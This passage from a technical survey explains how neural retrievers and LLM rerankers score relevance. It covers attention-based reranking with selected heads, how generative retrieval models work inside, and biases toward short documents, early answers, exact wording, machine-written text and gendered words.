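| Top 20 at the last token | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| All four groups | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The control with random heads shows that the model depends on the chosen heads, which make up less than a tenth of its 1,024. But removing the group closest to the answer did the most harm, and that might spoil the model's answers to any yes/no question. A test with questions unrelated to relevance would show whether it does. The heads at the query and document tokens are better candidates for judging relevance, but removing them did less harm. Liu and colleagues suggest that other components hold the same information.

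The stages looked similar in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and on a second set of questions. Similar stages don't imply similar rankings, though. In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, a Llama model's selection of articles became more varied as the number it could select grew, while a GPT model's became more repetitive.

### Scoring documents by attention

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su call their attention-based method in-context re-ranking (ICR). The prompt contains all the candidate documents, with the query at the end so that its tokens can attend to every document. A document's raw score is the attention it receives from the query:

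s(d) = (1 / |q|) · Σₕ Σₖ Σⱼ aₕ(k → j)

Here aₕ(k → j) is the attention from query token k to document token j in head h. The sums cover all heads, all query tokens and all document tokens, and |q| is the number of query tokens.

Some tokens, such as punctuation marks, attract attention whatever the query is. The method therefore runs the model again with "N/A" as the query and subtracts the second result from the first. Suppose that a page about carburettors gets a raw score of 0.35 for "heron diet" and 0.34 for "N/A", while a page about herons gets 0.30 and 0.10. After subtraction, the heron page ranks higher, with a score of 0.20 against 0.01 for the carburettor page.

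Across eleven test sets, ICR gave Llama 3.1 8B an average nDCG of 0.491, compared with 0.486 for RankGPT using the same model and 0.401 for BM25. ICR's lead over RankGPT was larger with Mistral (0.466 to 0.401), which often failed to write a usable list. But on the TREC 2020 web queries, Llama did much better with RankGPT, which has the model write out the order, scoring 0.639 against 0.519 with ICR.

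### Which heads to use

ICR adds up the attention from every head, including heads that have nothing to do with relevance. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) identifies the heads that attend most strongly to documents already known to be relevant. These are called QRHeads, and the paper uses 16 of them in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. With Llama 3.1 8B and shuffled documents, average nDCG was 0.475 with the QRHeads and 0.428 with all heads.

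Sixteen random heads still scored 0.375, so information about relevance seems to be widespread in the model's attention, with the selected heads giving a cleaner version of it.

A head can attend strongly to the relevant document and just as strongly to the others. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore score each head by

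S(h) = exp( s₊ / t ) / [ exp( s₊ / t ) + Σ exp( s₋ / t ) ]

where s₊ is the head's attention to the relevant document, each s₋ its attention to a non-relevant one, and t a constant that controls how much small differences count. Suppose head A gives 0.30 to the relevant document and 0.30 to each of two others, while head B gives 0.20 to the relevant one and 0.05 to each of the others. The QRHead rule prefers A. With t = 0.1, the contrastive score is 0.33 for A and 0.69 for B.

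The researchers call the heads with the highest scores CoRe heads and use eight per model, less than 1% of the total. In each of four models, these eight ranked documents better than all heads together, on average across 15 BEIR collections. Adding more heads soon made rankings worse. For queries from Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into Google, the best number was nine in Mistral and four in Llama. Heads chosen on medical, financial or fact-checking data had at least six of eight in common.

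CoRe heads are concentrated in the middle layers, and Tran and colleagues removed the last half of the network with almost no loss in ranking quality, which cut memory use by about 40%. Later layers can't influence attention in earlier ones, so if all eight heads are in the first half, removing the second half can't change their scores. The experiment therefore mainly confirms where the heads are, and it doesn't show that the later layers are unimportant when a model writes its answer.

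*Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* questions whether one fixed set of heads suits every query. For each training query, the researchers searched a pool of 64 heads for the combination of up to eight that best ranked the documents. They then trained a small network, the router, to predict suitable heads from a query alone. The table shows average nDCG with Llama 3.1 8B in two studies. BRIGHT is a benchmark of difficult questions, including some on programming and mathematics.

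| Heads used | BEIR, Tran and colleagues | BEIR, routing study | BRIGHT, Tran and colleagues | BRIGHT, routing study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads (ICR) | 0.502 | 0.485 | 0.214 | 0.162 |
| QRHeads | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.242 | 0.181 |
| CoRe heads | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.255 | 0.195 |
| Chosen for each query | – | 0.505 | – | 0.198 |

Choosing heads for each query helps only slightly. On BEIR, CoRe heads come first in one study and last in the other. The studies used different collections and first-stage searches, and Tran and colleagues reranked 40 candidates per query, while the routing study reranked 200. Which heads look like the model's "retrieval heads" evidently depends on such choices. With a smaller Llama model, the routing study found that using every head in layers 7 to 12 sometimes worked as well as using specially selected heads.

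Other researchers train the heads instead of only selecting them. *HeadRank* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that documents in the middle of a long list receive almost equal attention. After training on 211 queries, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had an average nDCG of 0.467, compared with 0.443 for its untrained CoRe heads. Because the training changes the attention itself, the improved ranker no longer shows how the original model judges relevance. *Re³Rank* (2026) combines retrieval heads with reasoning by the model and also takes its scores directly from attention.

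### What a good ranking from attention proves

If eight heads rank documents well, their attention must contain information about relevance. Ranking with them is like using a probe with hardly any trained weights, so the measurement itself is unlikely to have supplied this information. But as with a probe, good results don't show that the model uses the information when asked to rank.

The eight heads may also just be a good place to read off a result that much of the network computed. Where a head in layer 14 attends depends on a comparison of vectors that every earlier head and MLP helped to build, so the finding does not show that the eight heads compute the result alone.

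Zhang and colleagues disabled the top 32 QRHeads in Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model to find a single fact hidden in a long text. It failed almost completely. Disabling 32 heads that earlier researchers had identified because they copy words from the text did much less damage. The model therefore needs QRHeads to find information, a task related to judging relevance but simpler. A more direct test would be to disable them and have the model write out a ranking or answer "yes" or "no". Zhang and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why the heads work so well.

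The different methods do all point to the middle of the network. Fine-tuning RankLLaMA's attention matters most in layers 10 to 18, CoRe heads cluster in the middle layers, and Liu and colleagues found query-document heads in layers 8 and 10. *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026), which covers more than 167,000 query runs, also reports that attention in some layers is much more informative than in others. The middle layers may matter because, according to evidence cited in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), they represent text in a way partly shared between languages, before later layers specialise in producing output. Liu, Zhang and Tran and their colleagues all studied Llama 3.1 8B, so comparing their lists of heads would show whether they found the same ones.

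### Models that generate document identifiers

Generative retrieval trains a language model to store a document collection in its weights and to answer a query with the identifier of a relevant document. The model does not compare the query to any text. In *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models*, Reusch and Belinkov (2025) studied such models built on T5-large, in which an encoder processes the query and a 24-layer decoder produces the answer. Every document has its own token in the vocabulary, so the decoder's scores for these tokens rank the whole collection.

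They first tested where the model stores the documents. They trained four models, each without ten particular documents, and attached their encoders to the decoder of a model trained on all the documents. The combined models still ranked the right document first for seven or eight of the ten documents missing from the encoder's training. Even the encoder of an ordinary T5, with no retrieval training, worked for most queries. The knowledge of the documents must therefore be mostly in the decoder.

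Reusch and Belinkov divide the decoder into three stages:

1. In layers 0 to 6, MLPs prepare the decoder to receive the query.
2. In layers 7 to 17, cross-attention, which connects the decoder to the encoder, brings in information about the query.
3. In layers 18 to 23, MLPs use this information to raise the scores of particular documents.

The choice of ablation matters in the first stage. In the model with 10,000 documents, setting the output of the early MLPs to zero pushed the right document out of first place for 93% of queries, while replacing it with its average over queries did so for less than 1%. The later stages need the output of these MLPs, but that output hardly depends on the query. In the last stage, replacing output with its average affected 48% of queries, and up to 71% in models with larger collections.

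The researchers then removed or averaged two thirds of the decoder's 72 components at once. The model with 10,000 documents still put the right one in its top ten for 62% of queries, down from 64%. Other models kept 82% to 91% of their performance on this measure.

In the second stage, the model adds related words to the query before it introduces anything specific to a document. For "who won the football championship in 2002", one cross-attention head promoted "soccer" and "NFL" and another promoted "year", while document identifiers almost never appeared among the promoted tokens. In a cross-encoder, by contrast, information passes between the query and document from the early layers on.

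These findings concern queries that the models answered correctly, apart from the test with two thirds of the components removed. They also cover only the simplest kind of identifier. Many generative systems give each document a code of several tokens, which *A Systematic Study of Semantic ID Spaces for Generative Information Retrieval* (2026) describes as a sequence y₁, …, y_M. The probability of a document is then

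P(y | q) = P(y₁ | q) · P(y₂ | y₁, q) · … · P(y_M | y₁, …, y_{M−1}, q)

Such a model runs its decoder once for each token, and the early tokens narrow down the possible documents. The three stages might repeat for every token, or the model might do most of the computation on the first.

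## What besides relevance changes the score?

A document's score can change even when the answer it contains stays the same. Researchers measure this by comparing pairs of documents that give the same information but differ in one other respect, such as length or the position of the answer. Some of the effects they find are plain errors. Others come from cues that usually indicated relevance in the training data and cause ranking errors only in particular cases. Most of the evidence is behavioural and comes from bi-encoders, but researchers have also traced the effect of gendered words inside the models.

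### Short documents, early answers, exact wording and repetition

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built their pairs from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts. A template turns each fact into a query, such as "When was Seyhun born?". In four tests with 250 queries each, both documents contained the answer, and the bi-encoders tended to score the first version higher:

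- **Brevity:** the sentence with the answer on its own, against the same sentence followed by the rest of the article.
- **Position:** the answer at the beginning of the document, against the end.
- **Exact wording:** a document that uses the query's form of the name ("Seyhun"), against one that uses another form ("Houshang Seyhoun").
- **Repetition:** the answer followed by two sentences that name the subject again, against two that don't.

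They measured each preference with a paired t-statistic:

t = (average difference in score) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, a value of about 2 is statistically significant. For exact wording, t was 14.4 for a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO and 16.6 for Dragon+, another bi-encoder. Dividing these values by √250 gives average differences of 0.9 and 1.1 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the document with the exact name scored higher in more than 80% of pairs. Fayyaz and colleagues rate the effects of brevity and position as about as serious as that of exact wording, and the effect of repetition as less serious.

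In another test, both documents mentioned the subject but only one contained the answer. The best models scored the document with the answer higher, though often by a smaller margin than they gave a short document or an early match. The original Contriever, which was trained without relevance labels, tended to score the document without the answer higher.

The researchers then combined several of these features in a document that lacks the answer. It gives the subject's name twice, followed by a sentence that mentions the subject. The competing document, which has the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences, scored higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of pairs with six bi-encoders, 7.6% with ColBERTv2 and 8.0% with ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever.

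In one example, the document that answers a question about a video game's publisher is mostly about a town in Nigeria. Such a page is seldom relevant in ordinary search. BM25 would probably pass over it too, since, like the neural models, it rewards exact word matches and repetition and discounts long documents. These preferences are reasonable cues to relevance, but they become a fault when they outweigh the presence of the answer.

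The fault matters most when an AI system writes answers from the retrieved text. Fayyaz and colleagues added a sentence with a wrong answer to the misleading document, and five of the six bi-encoders scored that document above the correct one every time. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the correct document, but it did worse with the misleading document than with no document.

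The four preferences probably don't matter equally in practice. Of the 60 real retrieval failures the researchers examined, 33 involved a long document, 11 literal matching, 6 repetition and 2 position. The penalty for length may depend on how much text is added, because in *ABNIRML* adding a single non-relevant sentence often raised the score.

### Where the preference for early text comes from

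Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, tracked the position effect through the training of a T5-based bi-encoder that can read 2,048 tokens. For 1,130 MS MARCO queries whose relevant passage they could locate within a longer document, they moved that passage to ten different positions. Retrieval improved when the passage came first and got worse everywhere else. RepLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter retriever, showed the same pattern. Moving a passage also disrupts the text, but that alone wouldn't explain why moving it to the beginning helps.

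The model's training had three stages, and the researchers tested it after each:

1. **Language modelling.** The model learned to fill in missing words. It did this about equally well in all parts of a document, and its document vectors showed no clear preference for the beginning.
2. **Contrastive pre-training.** The model learned to give similar vectors to two random extracts from the same document. Document vectors now resembled the first tenth of the text most, and the similarity tended to fall towards the end.
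3. **Training on MS MARCO queries.** The preference for early text became stronger.

The extracts in the second stage came equally from all parts of the documents, so the training procedure didn't directly favour the beginning. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the model learned how people write for the web, where the first paragraphs often summarise the rest. In MS MARCO, the relevant passage also tends to come early, starting a median of 746 characters into the document.

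An early match is therefore a reasonable sign of relevance in web pages, but favoring early matches is a fault in texts such as contracts or long reports, where the answer may be anywhere.

### Negation

*NevIR* (2023), a benchmark by Weller and colleagues, tests whether rankers account for words such as "not". Each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked", and two queries, one matching each document. A ranker passes an item only if it prefers the right document for both queries, so random guessing passes 25% of the time (½ × ½).

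A ranker that ignores negation can score far below 25%, because it tends to prefer the same document for both queries. For a bi-encoder with query vectors q₁ and q₂ and document vectors d₁ and d₂, passing requires

q₁ · (d₁ − d₂) > 0 and q₂ · (d₁ − d₂) < 0

If the two queries have nearly the same vector, both products usually have the same sign and the model fails.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, confirmed the original results and added newer models. The table gives a selection from their 1,380 test pairs.

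| Ranker | Type | Both queries right |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | keyword formula | 2% |
| DPR | bi-encoder | 7% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | bi-encoder | 23% |
| GritLM-7B | bi-encoder | 39% |
| ColBERTv2 | late interaction | 13% |
| ColBERT (original) | late interaction | 20% |
| MonoT5-base | cross-encoder | 35% |
| MonoT5-3B | cross-encoder | 51% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | cross-encoder | 65% |
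| Mistral-7B | prompted, listwise | 46% |
| GPT-4o | prompted, listwise | 70% |
| o3-mini | prompted, listwise | 77% |

Models that read the query and document together generally do better, but other factors matter too. The jina reranker, with 278 million parameters, scored twice as high as RankLLaMA, which has 7 billion parameters and scored 32%. Reasoning before scoring seems to help. *Rank1* (2025) presents rerankers that reason about each document separately, and reports scores of 65% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 70% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

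Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, put the NevIR documents back among other search results. A language model, Qwen3-14B, got both queries right for 59% of pairs, compared with 43% for a BGE cross-encoder and 11% for a combination of keyword and embedding scores. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, partly because the researchers used the combined score to break ties. Qwen graded each passage from 0 to 4 and gave both documents the same grade in 27% of cases, which contained 61% of the remaining errors.

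They also found that a ranker can place the right document above the other one in its pair while placing both far down the list. One model trained only on the NevIR pairs ranked the right document higher for 57% of single queries, up from 52% for the combined score. But the mean reciprocal rank of the right document fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

The original benchmark lists human performance as 100%, but the labels may not be that clear. When Bian and colleagues had people review 76 of the queries, the reviewers called 19 of them ties and left four unresolved. In the 52 cases where they preferred one document and the search had found both, they disagreed with the official label five times, so a perfect score may not mean perfect judgement. The o3-mini result dates from early 2025, and much stronger language models have appeared since.

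Bi-encoders may represent negation better than their scores suggest. *NSFL* (2026) changes a document's score for the negated query to

2 · S(q₂, d) − S(q₁, d)

which doubles the difference between the two queries. This raised the share of pairs with both answers right by 19% to 25%. Part of that gain could come without any real signal, because exaggerating random differences would also move a score near zero towards 25%. The method needs the query without the negation as well, so it is more useful as a test than as a repair.

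Training on NevIR raised scores to around 50% for a bi-encoder and ColBERT, and to about 75% for MonoT5-base. Only MonoT5's improvement carried over to ExcluIR, a set of queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" The bi-encoder became much worse at ordinary search and began to return pages about the wrong famous people.

A ranker that ignores a negation makes an error whenever the negation reverses the answer, but this causes few errors on the usual training data, MS MARCO, which contains few negations. *NevIR* notes that people seem to avoid negations in search queries. A ranker that gives common words little weight, as BM25 does and MiniLM appears to, would also tend to overlook "not". No study covered here has traced how a ranker processes negation internally.

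### Text written by language models

In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers prefer text written by language models to human text with the same meaning, an effect they called source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite human passages and searched a collection containing both versions. Keyword methods showed no such consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

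Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the effect for four retrievers. They calculated nDCG separately for human and machine passages, then divided the difference by the average of the two. (The formula printed in the paper would give half the reported values.) On scientific claims, counting only the top result, ANCE scored 15.3 out of 100 for human passages and 24.7 for machine passages, a difference of −47%. For TAS-B the difference was −45%. Over the top five results, the differences shrank to −14% for ANCE and −10% for TAS-B.

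#### The perplexity explanation

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, proposed that retrievers favour predictable text. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ) )

Here p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the i-th word. If every word has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Machine-generated text usually has a lower perplexity than human-written text.

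The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite passages at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. ANCE's average score rose as average perplexity fell, with correlations stronger than −0.8 on three datasets. These correlations are between averages, so they are weak evidence about individual passages.

To estimate a causal effect, Wang and colleagues used a two-step regression that first predicts perplexity from whether a person or a machine wrote the passage, then predicts the score from that perplexity. The estimated effect was negative and significant in 10 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. With only two kinds of author, however, the estimate reduces to

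effect = (machine score − human score) / (machine perplexity − human perplexity)

using averages throughout. This attributes the whole difference in score to perplexity. If machine text also differs in length or word choice, and those differences affect the score, the estimate is wrong.

Wang and colleagues also showed mathematically, for a simplified network, that learning to predict words and learning to retrieve change the weights in similar directions. By this account, any retriever that starts from a language model will have the preference.

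#### Training on relevance labels

Two later studies contradict that account. Xion and Nejdl tested retrievers before they were trained on relevance labels and found no consistent preference. Before this training, Contriever favoured human text by 20% on scientific claims and 18% on Natural Questions. After training on MS MARCO, it favoured machine text by 26% and 23%. Training on human passages from Natural Questions instead produced a 96% preference for human text on that dataset, while training on machine versions of the same passages produced a 50% preference for machine text.

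They also checked whether the more predictable passage in each pair got the higher score. They measured predictability as perplexity, calculated from the retriever's own network with BERT's word-prediction component attached. The more predictable passage scored higher about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42% of the time for Contriever on scientific claims. This test is weak because retrieval training may have changed the network so much that the attached component no longer measures perplexity well.

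*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured LLM-generated text in all 70 retriever-dataset pairs, although some differences were not significant. The other eight had mixed preferences. Lengthening the LLM-generated passages changed the size of the preference but not its direction.

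Their explanation is that relevant passages in MS MARCO resemble machine-generated text. These passages have lower perplexity and use slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection. Within a query, perplexity correlated with the five retrievers' scores at only −0.02 to −0.03, so perplexity can be at most a small part of what the retrievers learned.

Huang and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the non-relevant passages used in training. In one version, they used passages relevant to other queries, so the relevant and non-relevant passages had a similar style. The model's preference for machine text was then −0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.109 when it trained only against difficult non-relevant passages from the collection. The model trained on similar-style passages also ranked less well, and the researchers acknowledge that the change affects more than style.

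The preference can also be weakened without retraining, by removing from each passage vector the average direction from human to machine text. Causal probing uses the same operation. On five datasets, the average preference weakened from −0.093 to −0.009 for ANCE but only from −0.150 to −0.098 for TAS-B.

The evidence thus suggests that the bias towards machine-written text comes from training data rather than being inherent to the models. A clear, specific style may be a reasonable sign of a useful passage in MS MARCO, but ranking one of two equivalent passages higher because of its style is an error.

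### Gendered words, traced inside the models

In their 2026 study of gender, Chen and colleagues used 118 search queries that don't specify a gender, such as "career opportunities nurse". Each document had a male, a female and a neutral version, for example recommending nursing to "men", "women" or "you". Many documents scored about the same in all three versions. Where the scores differed, the neutral version tended to score highest, and the male version tended to score higher than the female one.

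The score gap between male and female versions of a document is a fault, since the queries give no reason for it. The neutral version's higher score is sometimes fair. For example, for the query "when is a partner too tall?", the neutral document contains the query word "partner", while the gendered ones replace it.

Activation patching showed that the difference in score is already present in the word embeddings. As in the TAS-B experiments, the design guarantees this. What happens next depends on how the model produces its document vector. Chen and colleagues studied three models that use the final vector of [CLS] and two that average the vectors of all tokens:

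- In the [CLS] models, the effect moves from the gendered words to [CLS] in the later layers, through attention.
- In the averaging models, it stays at the gendered words, whose vectors go directly into the average.

The late heads described earlier pass the difference to the final vectors. In the DistilBERT models, including TAS-B, heads 5.3 and 5.11 have the strongest effects, and 4.1, 4.5 and 4.10 have weaker ones. In the 12-layer BERT, the corresponding heads in the last layer were 11.3 and 11.11. The head numbers within the last layer probably match because DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, so the agreement between these models is weaker evidence of a general mechanism than it seems.

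Replacing the heads' outputs with averages reduced the differences in score, especially between male and female versions. It didn't eliminate the largest differences between neutral and gendered versions, which often involved a neutral word that was also in the query. When the researchers left those documents out, the reduction was more even. This supports the earlier evidence that the heads also carry word matches, so removing them could harm the ranking, but the researchers didn't measure whether it did.

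The researchers also tried steering, which adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the model's internal values:

h′ = h + α · v

Here v is the average difference between two versions, such as male and female, and α sets the strength and direction of the steering. The tests used values of α from −5 to 5 on 100 documents. At the word embeddings, steering in either direction shrank the gap between male and female versions. A correction for gender should have opposite effects in opposite directions, so the steering may only be adding noise that drowns out the difference. At the late heads, steering one way favoured female versions and the other way favoured male ones. Steering there gives more control, but the vector may also alter word matching.
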